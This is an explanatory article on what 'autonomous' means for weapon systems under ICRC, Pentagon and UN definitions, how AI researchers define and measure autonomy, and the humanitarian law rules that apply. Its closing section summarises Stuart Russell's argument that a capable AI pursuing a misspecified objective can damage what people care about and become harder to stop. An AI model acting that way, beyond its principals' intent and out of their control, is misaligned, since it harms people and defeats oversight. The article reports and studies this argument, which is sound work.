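# Meanings of autonomy in AI and human control of weapon systems

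## What is an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. In military usage, to "engage" a target means to apply force to it. United Nations documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, and campaigners and newspapers often write "killer robots". AI researchers also use "autonomous" to describe cars and software, but in the weapons debate the word nearly always refers to selecting and engaging targets.

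Weapons of this kind are decades old. The United States fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and the Navy's close-in guns in the 1980s, according to *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the US Department of Defense. Both weapons can detect an incoming threat and fire at it faster than any person could. The land mine is older still and works on the same principle with far simpler parts.

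The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use them mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. But armed forces are also bringing AI into targeting, developing swarms, and seeking autonomous weapons for more kinds of target and situation. These changes raise the two central questions in the debate: how well people can foresee what such a weapon will strike, and how much of the judgement about a strike must stay with them.

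### From sensor to strike

Between activation and impact, an autonomous weapon runs through a cycle of four steps. First, a sensor measures something physical, such as heat, light, movement, weight, sound or a radar signal. Software or a simple mechanism then compares the measurement with a stored pattern, and if they match, the weapon has identified a potential target. Next, the weapon selects one match to attack, a step that matters when several objects fit the pattern at once. Finally, it engages the target by firing, diving or exploding.

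A land mine combines measurement, matching and triggering in one step, when a foot or wheel presses on it. A ship's close-in gun system performs these steps separately. Its radar detects several objects, its software identifies the incoming missiles and ranks them by urgency, and the gun fires at the most urgent one. Verbs like "select" are shorthand for such processes. The ICRC resists calling them decisions because a human always decides to launch the weapon.

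People describe the operator's place in this cycle as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until someone has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the system completes the cycle by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system completes the cycle after activation without anyone approving or supervising it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, matches these phrases to the American military's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous because it fires if the operator does nothing, whereas a weapon with a human in the loop does not.

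The same machine could be an autonomous weapon or a semi-autonomous one, depending on how its owners choose to run it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. Horowitz and Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, conclude that autonomy is a spectrum and that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. That seems right as a description of the engineering, but a legal rule still needs a line somewhere on the spectrum,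 and much of the diplomatic argument has been about where to draw it.

### Target profiles

The stored pattern in the second step of the cycle is the target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. It might be the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction. A profile describes a kind of target rather than a particular one. With most other weapons, the commander chooses the particular target and, within narrow limits, the time, as when ordering a guided bomb onto a bridge. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a profile, an area and a length of time, and the first thing in that area to fit the profile triggers the strike. According to the ICRC, users of such weapons "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will be struck, or precisely when and where.

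Suppose a commander sends a munition to circle over a stretch of front for two hours and dive on any air-defence radar that starts transmitting. The commander may know that the enemy has several radars there, but not which one will transmit first, where it will be, or who will be standing nearby. Such uncertainty is much greater for a mine that lies in a field for years than for a gun that fires only at fast objects closing on a warship in open sea.

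An object can match a weapon's target profile without being what the user meant to attack. The ICRC gives the example of a profile meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which could also match similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. It contrasts this with a profile based on the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match.

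Engineers can write the pattern themselves, or software can learn it from data. In older air-defence systems, programmers generally wrote it as explicit rules, such as one that classes an object approaching above a certain speed and below a certain height as a missile. Anyone with the code can see what will trigger the gun. To build a learned system, engineers give the software thousands of labelled images, say of tanks and of other vehicles, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. The resulting pattern is spread across the parameters, and people cannot read it the way they can read a written rule. A learned system copes with more varied scenes than hand-written rules do, but its makers find it harder to predict what it will do. A weapon can be autonomous with either kind of software or with no software at all.

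### Three working definitions

The definitions that matter most in practice come from the US military, the ICRC and the talks at the United Nations. All of them define an autonomous weapon by what it can do without a person. Unlike some other proposals, none of them requires the machine to understand anything.

The American definition dates from 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still track objects, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home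 in by itself.

The classification therefore depends largely on what counts as a specific group. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts but a model of tank does not, so the same munition is a semi-autonomous weapon when an operator sends it against a particular column on the road and an autonomous one when the operator sends it against any tank of that model in the valley. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether the operator's choice still covers them, and the directive does not resolve the question.

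*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* also notes that the revision changed "human operator" in the 2012 definitions to "operator". The directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it may seem. The directive's exclusions matter more. It does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, or systems that are not weapons.

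The ICRC also defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets, but it specifies what triggers the force. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when information from its sensors matches a generalized target profile. The definition therefore covers mines, certain loitering munitions (small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area until they strike something), the close-in guns of warships, and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle. It does not cover a weapon merely because it navigates autonomously or locks on to a target that someone has already picked.

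The third definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and in 2017 handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the treaty's 128 countries will continue talking until 2028.

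The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention ..." in those tasks. A system still qualifies if an operator has set the parameters of the target, or if its users employ it in ways that kill nobody. The draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later. It calls this description a "characterization", a more cautious term than "definition".

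### The dispute over "identify"

Delegates in Geneva spent much of a week in September 2025 discussing whether the UN draft should include an extra verb, "identify". The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had proposed a text with only "select and engage". Several delegations supported it, but a few others wanted to restore "identify", which had been in earlier drafts. According to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, it then emerged that delegations understood the word differently. Some took it to mean recognising an object on the battlefield that fits a profile, while others took it to mean working out the profile in the first place.

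The choice between these readings determines how many weapons the text covers. A weapon must meet the condition set by every verb, so each added verb is a further condition. If identifying means recognizing a target, the added condition changes almost nothing, because a weapon cannot select an object without first registering a match. The Pentagon directive already defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement. If identifying means creating the target profile, the text would cover only machines that draw up their own description of what to attack. People write or train the profiles of today's weapons before anyone activates them, so the text would exclude the ship's gun, the radar-hunting munition and the mine. The ICRC also warned during the session that this reading would leave many autonomous weapons outside the text.

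On the last day of the September session, the chair tabled compromise language from the ICRC that restored "identify" and explained it in a sub-paragraph. The December draft includes both the verb and the sentence about operators who set target parameters, and that sentence rules out the narrow reading. On 28 January 2026, In den Bosch presented the revised text to observers in an online consultation, which Acheson (2026) reported on in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

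By August the characterization had become paragraph 25 of the group's draft report. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) called it "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of a later meeting. During the final session, delegations had asked what the paragraph meant by a "specific group of targets". The answer, recorded in the UN transcript of the session, is close to the Pentagon's position. It defines such a group as one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still falls within the characterization.

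Delegations have argued for even longer about the word "lethal". China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among those that wanted to keep it because it is in the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and others thought it unnecessary. According to Varella, they argued that the law of armed conflict does not distinguish between weapons by their lethality, and that killing is a result of using a weapon rather than a property of the weapon. The sub-paragraph on uses that kill nobody keeps the word but removes most of its effect.

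### Sorting actual systems

The table applies the three definitions to six kinds of system. Where a source does not explicitly classify a system, the entry follows from the wording of its definition.

| System | ICRC | Department of Defense | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Autonomous, though technically crude | Outside the directive | Arguably inside; states may exclude it later |
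| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Inside |
| Harpy, a munition that hunts radars | Autonomous | Autonomous | Inside |
| Drone that homes on a target its pilot chose before the link failed | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Remotely piloted drone whose crew picks each target | Not autonomous | Not autonomous; its homing missiles may be semi-autonomous | Outside |
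| Software that only lists targets | Not a weapon | Outside the directive | Outside, unless integrated with a weapon |

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon designed in the early 1990s, detects and destroys radar emitters. An operator decides to launch it and knows what type of target it will hit. But radar emitters are a class of target, not a specific group, so Just Security treats the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The weapon contains nothing that people would now call advanced AI.

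Drones that lose their radio link are the hardest to classify, because they include two different kinds of weapon. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target by themselves after the connection dropped, but a human operator had already chosen the target. A drone that searches for a new target after the link fails is autonomous under all three definitions. The two can look alike from the outside. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

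Ukrainian intelligence, the main source of evidence on a newer Russian munition called the V2U, described it as autonomous. The V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, pilots picked the final target groups on their screens, while onboard software could steer the drones and rank targets after the signal was lost. Under the American definition, these drones appear semi-autonomous, as long as the software ranked only targets in the groups the pilots had chosen.

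Militaries class target-listing software as a decision-support system. Horowitz and Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, place it at an earlier stage of an operation than the use of weapons. The software recommends targets to commanders, people decide whether to proceed, and other people then use weapons that may or may not be autonomous. All three definitions leave this software out, even though it can influence which people and buildings an armed force attacks. The exclusion depends on people making a decision between the recommendation and the attack. If a military connected the software directly to a launcher, the UN wording would cover the result, because it would be a combination of a weapon and technological components that identifies, selects and engages targets.

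### The rules that any attack must meet

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons as a class, but international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, applies to them as it does to every weapon. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate, and they bind the people who plan, order and carry out attacks.

Distinction means that those people may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or sick are also protected. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military objectives by their nature. Others are military objectives only temporarily. For example, a civilian lorry is a lawful target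 while it carries troops to the front, but usually not before or after.

People are even harder than lorries to classify with a fixed target profile. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it to fire may produce similar sensor readings, and that states do not even agree whether a white flag signals surrender or a wish to negotiate. It has difficulty envisaging realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification, tracking and engagement can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Both claims can be true, because the American one is about accuracy against plainly military objects and the ICRC's is about targets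 whose status depends on context.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must judge this before each attack, and both the expected harm and the military advantage vary with time and place. A radar matches the same target profile in a desert as it does beside a block of flats, but the expected harm to civilians is greater beside the flats.

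Under the rule of precautions, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations.

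Users of an ordinary weapon can make most of these judgements about a particular target, but users of an autonomous weapon have to make them before they know what the target will be. Lawyers disagree about whether an "attack" by such a weapon begins when a person activates it or only when something triggers it. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, the last moment at which the system needs a person. On that view, the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active.

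## What do AI researchers mean by autonomy?

AI researchers usually call a system autonomous if it carries out a task by sensing and choosing actions for itself, without anyone directing each step. The definitions of an autonomous weapon apply that idea to two steps, selecting a target and engaging it. Researchers use the word much more widely, for thermostats, mail-sorting programs, Mars rovers and simulated animals. Some require only that nobody intervenes, while others also require the system to learn from experience or generate its own goals. A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode fires without anyone intervening but neither learns nor sets goals, so it is autonomous only by the first standard.

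### Acting without direct intervention

In the 1990s, programmers were writing "software agents" to search networks or sort mail for users, and researchers tried to say how an agent differed from an ordinary program. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of the field, lists four properties of an agent. The first is autonomy, which means that agents "operate without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have some control over their actions and internal state. The other three are exchanging messages with other agents or people, responding in time to changes around them, and taking the initiative in pursuing goals.

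"Control" here has a mechanical meaning. A remote-controlled toy car has no control over its actions in this sense, because a child makes every turn with a joystick. If someone fits the car with a light sensor and a small circuit that steers it along a painted line, the car is autonomous for the task of following the line, because the sensor reading and the circuit determine its turns. Wooldridge and Jennings call their list a weak notion of agency. On a stronger notion, which they found mainly among AI researchers, designers also describe or build the system in terms of beliefs, intentions and obligations. Autonomy is already part of the weak notion, so a system can be autonomous without being described or built in those terms.

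Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to define an autonomous agent more exactly. Their definition requires that it be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over a period of time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and that its actions affect what it senses later. The agenda can be a goal that a designer built in. They accept that a thermostat qualifies, because it measures the temperature and switches the heating, which changes its next reading. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone starts it again. A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document is ruled out for the same reasons, but one that corrects words as the writer types might qualify.

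This definition does not match the ones diplomats use for weapons. A close-in gun meets it, because shooting down a missile changes the radar picture that the gun's software processes next. A land mine senses and acts, but it arguably fails the definition because the explosion destroys it before its action can affect what it senses. The ICRC still counts mines as autonomous weapons, because it is concerned with who or what triggers the force and so does not require a continuing loop of sensing and acting.

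Franklin and Graesser also separated autonomy from learning and flexibility, which people often assume come with it. In their classification, an autonomous system controls its own actions, a learning system changes its behaviour from experience, and a flexible system does not follow a script. Every agent has to be autonomous, but it need not learn or be flexible.

### Learning in place of built-in knowledge

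Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use "autonomy" differently in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook first published in 1995. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on its own percepts (the inputs from its sensors) and what it learns from them. One of their examples is a dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away during the journey, the beetle continues and makes the movements of plugging the nest anyway. Evolution has built into its behavior the assumption that it still has the ball, and the beetle does not adjust when that assumption is wrong.

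By this standard the thermostat has almost no autonomy, since its designer fixed the rule it follows. The same is true of an air-defence gun that runs on hand-written rules, even if no operator touches it for a week. A learned system has more autonomy, because much of its behaviour comes from data. But if its makers freeze its parameters before fielding it, it stops adapting, and what it learned in training begins to resemble the beetle's built-in assumption.

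Wooldridge and Jennings call a system autonomous if it can act without its operator, whereas Russell and Norvig judge autonomy by how far a system can act without relying on its designer's foresight. Military usage follows Wooldridge and Jennings. Omicini's lecture slides *On Autonomy* quote a US military roadmap for unmanned systems covering 2011 to 2036, which describes an autonomous system as one that chooses its behaviour to reach a goal humans have set. The roadmap mentions machine learning only as something designers may add.

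### Autonomous from whom, and for what

Wooldridge and Jennings took their wording on autonomy from the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, but their short definition leaves out his point that autonomy is a relation. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) argued that a system is autonomous from something, which may be its environment or other agents. It is autonomous from its environment if the current stimulus does not alone determine what it does, so the same input can lead to different actions depending on its internal state. Autonomy from other agents can be executive, which concerns the means of reaching a goal, or motivational, which concerns the goal itself.

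*Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) added that the relation also involves a particular goal and resource. An agent that lacks autonomy for that goal and resource depends on whoever or whatever supplies the resource. We therefore can't say whether a drone is autonomous without specifying from whom, for which goal and with respect to which resource. A drone can be autonomous from its pilot for steering but depend on the pilot to choose the target and on navigation satellites for its position. If an enemy jams the satellites, the drone may also lose its ability to steer without the pilot.

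People create this kind of autonomy when they delegate. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) places delegation on a range from closed to open. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to carry it out. In open delegation, the client specifies a result or an abstract action and leaves the contractor to work out how to achieve it. The client may also let the contractor decide when to act, or whether to act at all. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the decisions left to the contractor its discretion. Even an "if this happens, do that" order with a fully specified condition gives the contractor some discretion, because the contractor has to establish whether the condition holds.

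A commander who launches a radar-hunting munition gives an order of that form. The target profile sets the condition, and the munition's seeker and software test whether it is met. Falcone and Castelfranchi also explain why the commander does not name a particular radar. Clients often delegate openly because they do not know enough about the situation in advance, and the plan needs local, up-to-date information to succeed. Autonomy is therefore most useful to an armed force in the situations its commanders can least describe beforehand, which are also those where it is hardest to foresee what the weapon will do.

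A client that delegates an action to a contractor can check the result itself, have a third party check it, leave the checking to the contractor, or let nobody check. For example, two units could fire identical munitions with identical orders, but only one might send a reconnaissance drone to see what its munition hit.

Some researchers reserve "autonomous" for systems that generate their own goals, which would exclude a weapon that only matches targets to a profile. *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) found no agreement on the definition even within artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software and machines. It divided the accounts into behavioural ones, about what a system does, and constitutive ones, about how it is made up. The usual model for the constitutive kind is a living cell, which continually produces its own parts. Researchers who study behaviour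 tend to play down the difference between machines and organisms, while those who study constitution tend to treat it as absolute. The rules of war concern behaviour, since a munition does the same damage whether or not it maintains itself as a cell does.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

An engineer who calls a vehicle autonomous may mean that it can take care of itself without help, or that it is free from outside control and can act without permission. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) calls the first self-sufficiency, like that of a person who can live independently, and the second self-directedness, like that of an autonomous region of a country.

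A machine can have the capability to act on its own without the freedom to do so, or the freedom without the capability. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than their operators allowed. Because a mistake on Mars would have been very expensive, a large team of engineers managed the rovers' activities in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, in which people let a machine act freely in a situation that exceeds its capabilities. A machine with little capability and little freedom is a burden on its operators. Even a machine with plenty of both can cause trouble if the people working with it cannot observe or understand what it is doing.

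A weapon's self-sufficiency depends on whether its software can, for example, tell a tank from a tractor in fog, and its self-directedness depends on whether it is allowed to fire before a person has checked the target. The Pentagon, ICRC and UN definitions are almost entirely about self-directedness. A weapon that picks targets badly is still autonomous under these definitions, because it still selects and engages them. The worrying combination is over-trust, in which a weapon is allowed to do more on its own than it can do reliably. A reader can't tell whether a weapon has this problem from the word "autonomous" in a brochure.

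Self-sufficiency also varies with the situation. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that a household thermostat is self-sufficient in a house but was not designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. Similarly, a Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous, yet depends on a team for tasks that no single person can do, and the team depends on the wider Navy. They conclude that "autonomous system" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer, since nothing performs competently at every task in every situation. That conclusion is stronger than necessary, because the phrase does no harm if one always names the task and the conditions, and engineers are unlikely to give it up.

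### Measuring autonomy in bits

These are all verbal definitions. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) noted that quantitative measures were surprisingly rare and proposed one they described as tentative. It starts by dividing a system from its environment, then measures how much the system's own past contributes to its next state, given what the environment was doing.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that one can already predict carries none. Let S be the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the present state of its environment. The simplest version of the measure is then

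A = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

where H(S′ | E) is the uncertainty about the next state that remains for someone who knows the environment, and H(S′ | S, E) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the system's present state as well. The full proposal allows for a longer history of the environment, but a single moment is enough to see how it works.

Three machines can each be in state 0 or state 1. At every step, each machine receives an input of 0 or 1 from a fair coin toss, and this input is its whole environment. The first machine copies the input as its new state. The second ignores the input and sets its state by tossing its own coin. The third combines its state with the input using XOR ("exclusive or"), so it keeps its state when the input is 0 and switches when the input is 1.

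| Machine | Uncertainty, knowing the input | Uncertainty, knowing input and present state | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Tosses its own coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Present state XOR input | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The copier scores zero because its input fully determines its next state. The coin-tosser is independent of its input but also scores zero, because its present state does not affect its next one. The measure thus has the advantage of not counting randomness as autonomy. For the XOR machine, the input alone leaves both next states equally likely, but the input and present state together determine the next state.

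The XOR machine also reveals a problem with the measure. Knowing only the machine's present state, or only its input, does not help an observer predict its next state. The full bit of information comes from knowing both, and information theorists call such information synergistic. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledged that in such cases one cannot attribute the effect to the system or to the environment alone. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, split the measure into a synergistic part and a part unique to the system's own state. They suspect that the unique part is the better measure of autonomy, but they leave the question open. If only the unique part counts, the XOR machine scores zero instead of one bit. A light that blinks on and off regardless of its input still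 scores one bit, provided that the observer does not already know whether it is on or off.

The XOR machine's bit of measured autonomy is also open to doubt because it is a memory of what the environment did earlier. The machine's present state records whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s since it started. Anyone with the starting state and the complete list of inputs could work out the next state without looking at the machine, and the score would fall to zero. Bertschinger (2009), in the research summary *Autonomy*, reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, asks whether memory of the environment should count towards autonomy at all.

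The formula also needs changing when the system acts on its environment. If the system fully controls its environment, the environment's state reflects the system's earlier actions, so subtracting the environment's influence would subtract the system's own. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore leave the environment out in that case and measure only how well the system's present state predicts its next one. When influence runs both ways, researchers cannot tell from the observed correlations which side caused what. Bertschinger and colleagues offer a causal version of the measure that can separate the two influences if the system's connections are already known.

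Ingel and colleagues tested the measure on software that learns by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). The software had to reproduce the repeating sequence 2, 1, 1, while the experimenters hid the current symbol with a fixed probability. They used eleven probabilities from 0 to 1 and trained the software from 30 random starting points at each. In one run, with nine in ten symbols hidden, the software's score rose from about two-thirds, which it could get by always answering 1, to nearly perfect. The autonomy term made up a small share of the total information about the software's next internal state when the experimenters hid at most half the symbols. It made up most of that information when they hid more, because the software could then succeed only by carrying the pattern in its memory.

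Autonomy in this sense rose because the software received less input, not because anyone had given it more freedom or a wider range of tasks. Albantakis, who compared many such measures on small evolved neural networks, notes that values drawn from observed activity depend on the task environment and are not intrinsic properties of the agent. If the XOR machine receives only zeros from a known starting state, it never changes, so its one bit disappears. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, proposed a more practical alternative that tests how much a variable's past improves predictions of its future beyond what external variables provide. This test also measures prediction from observed behaviour.

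A manufacturer therefore could not label a weapon's autonomy with a number of bits. But the formula makes Castelfranchi's point precise, because whoever applies it must first decide what to put in E. If E contains the operator's commands, the formula measures independence from the operator. Adding the radar signals to E makes it also measure independence from the enemy's radar, and such independence would be a fault in a radar-hunting munition.

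### Scales of autonomy

Engineers who need a number have mostly used ordered levels instead. The best-known scale comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000 roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
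3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer informs the person afterwards only on request.
9. The computer informs the person afterwards only if its own program calls for it.
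10. The computer decides and acts on everything, and ignores the person.

Software that lists targets for a commander is at levels 2 to 4. A weapon with a human in the loop is at level 5, and one with a human on the loop is usually near level 6.

Newer scales address AI agents, which today are usually programs built around a language model that carry out long tasks such as fixing software or arranging a trip. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role. From the lowest level to the highest, the user is an operator who directs the work, a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice or preferences, an approver who signs off on certain actions, and an observer. The paper treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. This is close to the distinction Bradshaw and colleagues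 draw between what a machine can do and what people let it do.

The main objection to all such scales is that a single level does not show which function people have delegated. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department give up the debate over levels. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that each can have its own division of work between person and computer. For example, one munition might plan its own route but need approval for each target, while another picks its own targets but needs approval for each change of route. Both might be rated level five, although only the second is an autonomous weapon.

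Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels often cannot be clearly ranked. A level 3 system that shows a commander three possible targets out of three hundred may shape the outcome more than a level 6 system that gives the commander ten minutes to veto. They also complain that the levels describe how to divide work between people and machines but not how the two should work together, where many of the practical difficulties arise.

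Those who use autonomy scales can reply that people need a summary. *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (Lodwich, 2016) explains why companies want a measure of autonomy. To a customer, "autonomous" suggests that a product will need less monitoring and troubleshooting, and will keep working when the link to its operator fails. Buyers want to compare products on these points but cannot study the control software of each.

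This is a fair argument for a summary, but a weak one for a single number. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already suggested a better approach in 2000, applying levels separately to acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. A buyer can read four numbers nearly as easily as one. The legal definitions of autonomous weapons avoid much of the difficulty by naming the functions that matter.

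### Autonomy without intelligence, and the reverse

People often use "autonomous" as if it meant automated, intelligent, general or able to learn. These properties sometimes occur together, but each also occurs without the others.

Automation means using a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. The payroll program automates a clerk's calculations by a fixed procedure, but it is not autonomous by Franklin and Graesser's test. People and animals normally have autonomy without automation, and Franklin and Graesser accept a school teacher as an example of an agent. The thermostat is autonomous within its one task, but it has no intelligence or generality and does not learn.

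MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, shows intelligence without autonomy. It reasoned about blood infections from several hundred hand-written rules, but a doctor had to type in the findings and decide what to do with the advice. It covered no other subject and did not learn from its cases. A bomb-disposal robot under full remote control shows generality alone. It can open doors, lift packages and cut wires, but a person steers every movement. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word learns its owner's habits, but it adds a suggested word to the message only when the owner taps it.

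A language model that answers one question at a time is general and has learned a great deal, but it has little autonomy. Programmers can turn the same model into an agent, without changing its parameters, by repeatedly letting its output run other programs and feeding the results back to it as input until the task is done. The model then takes more steps between one human instruction and the next.

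Weapons can differ in the same way. Suppose a manufacturer sells two versions of a munition that circles over an area. The basic version has a radio receiver and a short list of radar frequencies. After launch, it circles until it detects a signal on the list, then dives at the source. Its rule is simple, and it has no link to an operator. The advanced version has cameras and a learned system that recognises forty types of vehicle, plans its own route around air defences and predicts where a moving target will be in a minute. It sends pictures to an operator and cannot dive until the operator approves that particular target.

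The basic munition is highly autonomous from its operator in selecting and engaging targets. The advanced one has hardly any autonomy in that task, although it is far more sophisticated and navigates with much less help.

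## Does an autonomous machine need consciousness, a will or malice?

A machine does not need consciousness, a will or malice to select and strike a target. A radar-hunting munition has no awareness of the radar's crew and no feelings about them, yet AI researchers and weapons lawyers can both call it autonomous. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine needs these qualities before anyone can blame it, or before its killing could be morally acceptable. Two governments once defined autonomous weapons as having something like a mind.

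### Competence without malice

Stuart Russell has argued for years that the danger from advanced AI lies in its competence. In a 2019 New York Times article, excerpted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), he dismissed the film plot in which a robot "becomes conscious and decides to hate humans". Machines have no objectives of their own, so people give them objectives, and a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve the one it is given. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls this the standard model of AI, in which designers build a system to optimize a fixed, known objective. Russell expects the model to become untenable in real-world use because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly.

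The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A machine built on the standard model takes the actions that it calculates will best achieve the objective people gave it.
2. A more capable machine uses more information and looks further ahead, so it is more likely to achieve that objective and harder for people to anticipate or stop.
3. In real-world tasks, people usually leave something they care about out of the objective, or state it wrongly.
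4. Therefore, a more capable machine can do more damage to whatever they left out.

None of the premises is about awareness, anger or a wish for power. In an interview with the NZ Herald, Russell also compares people's possible future to the position of gorillas today. Humans dominate gorillas because humans are more intelligent, and they did not need to hate them to do so.

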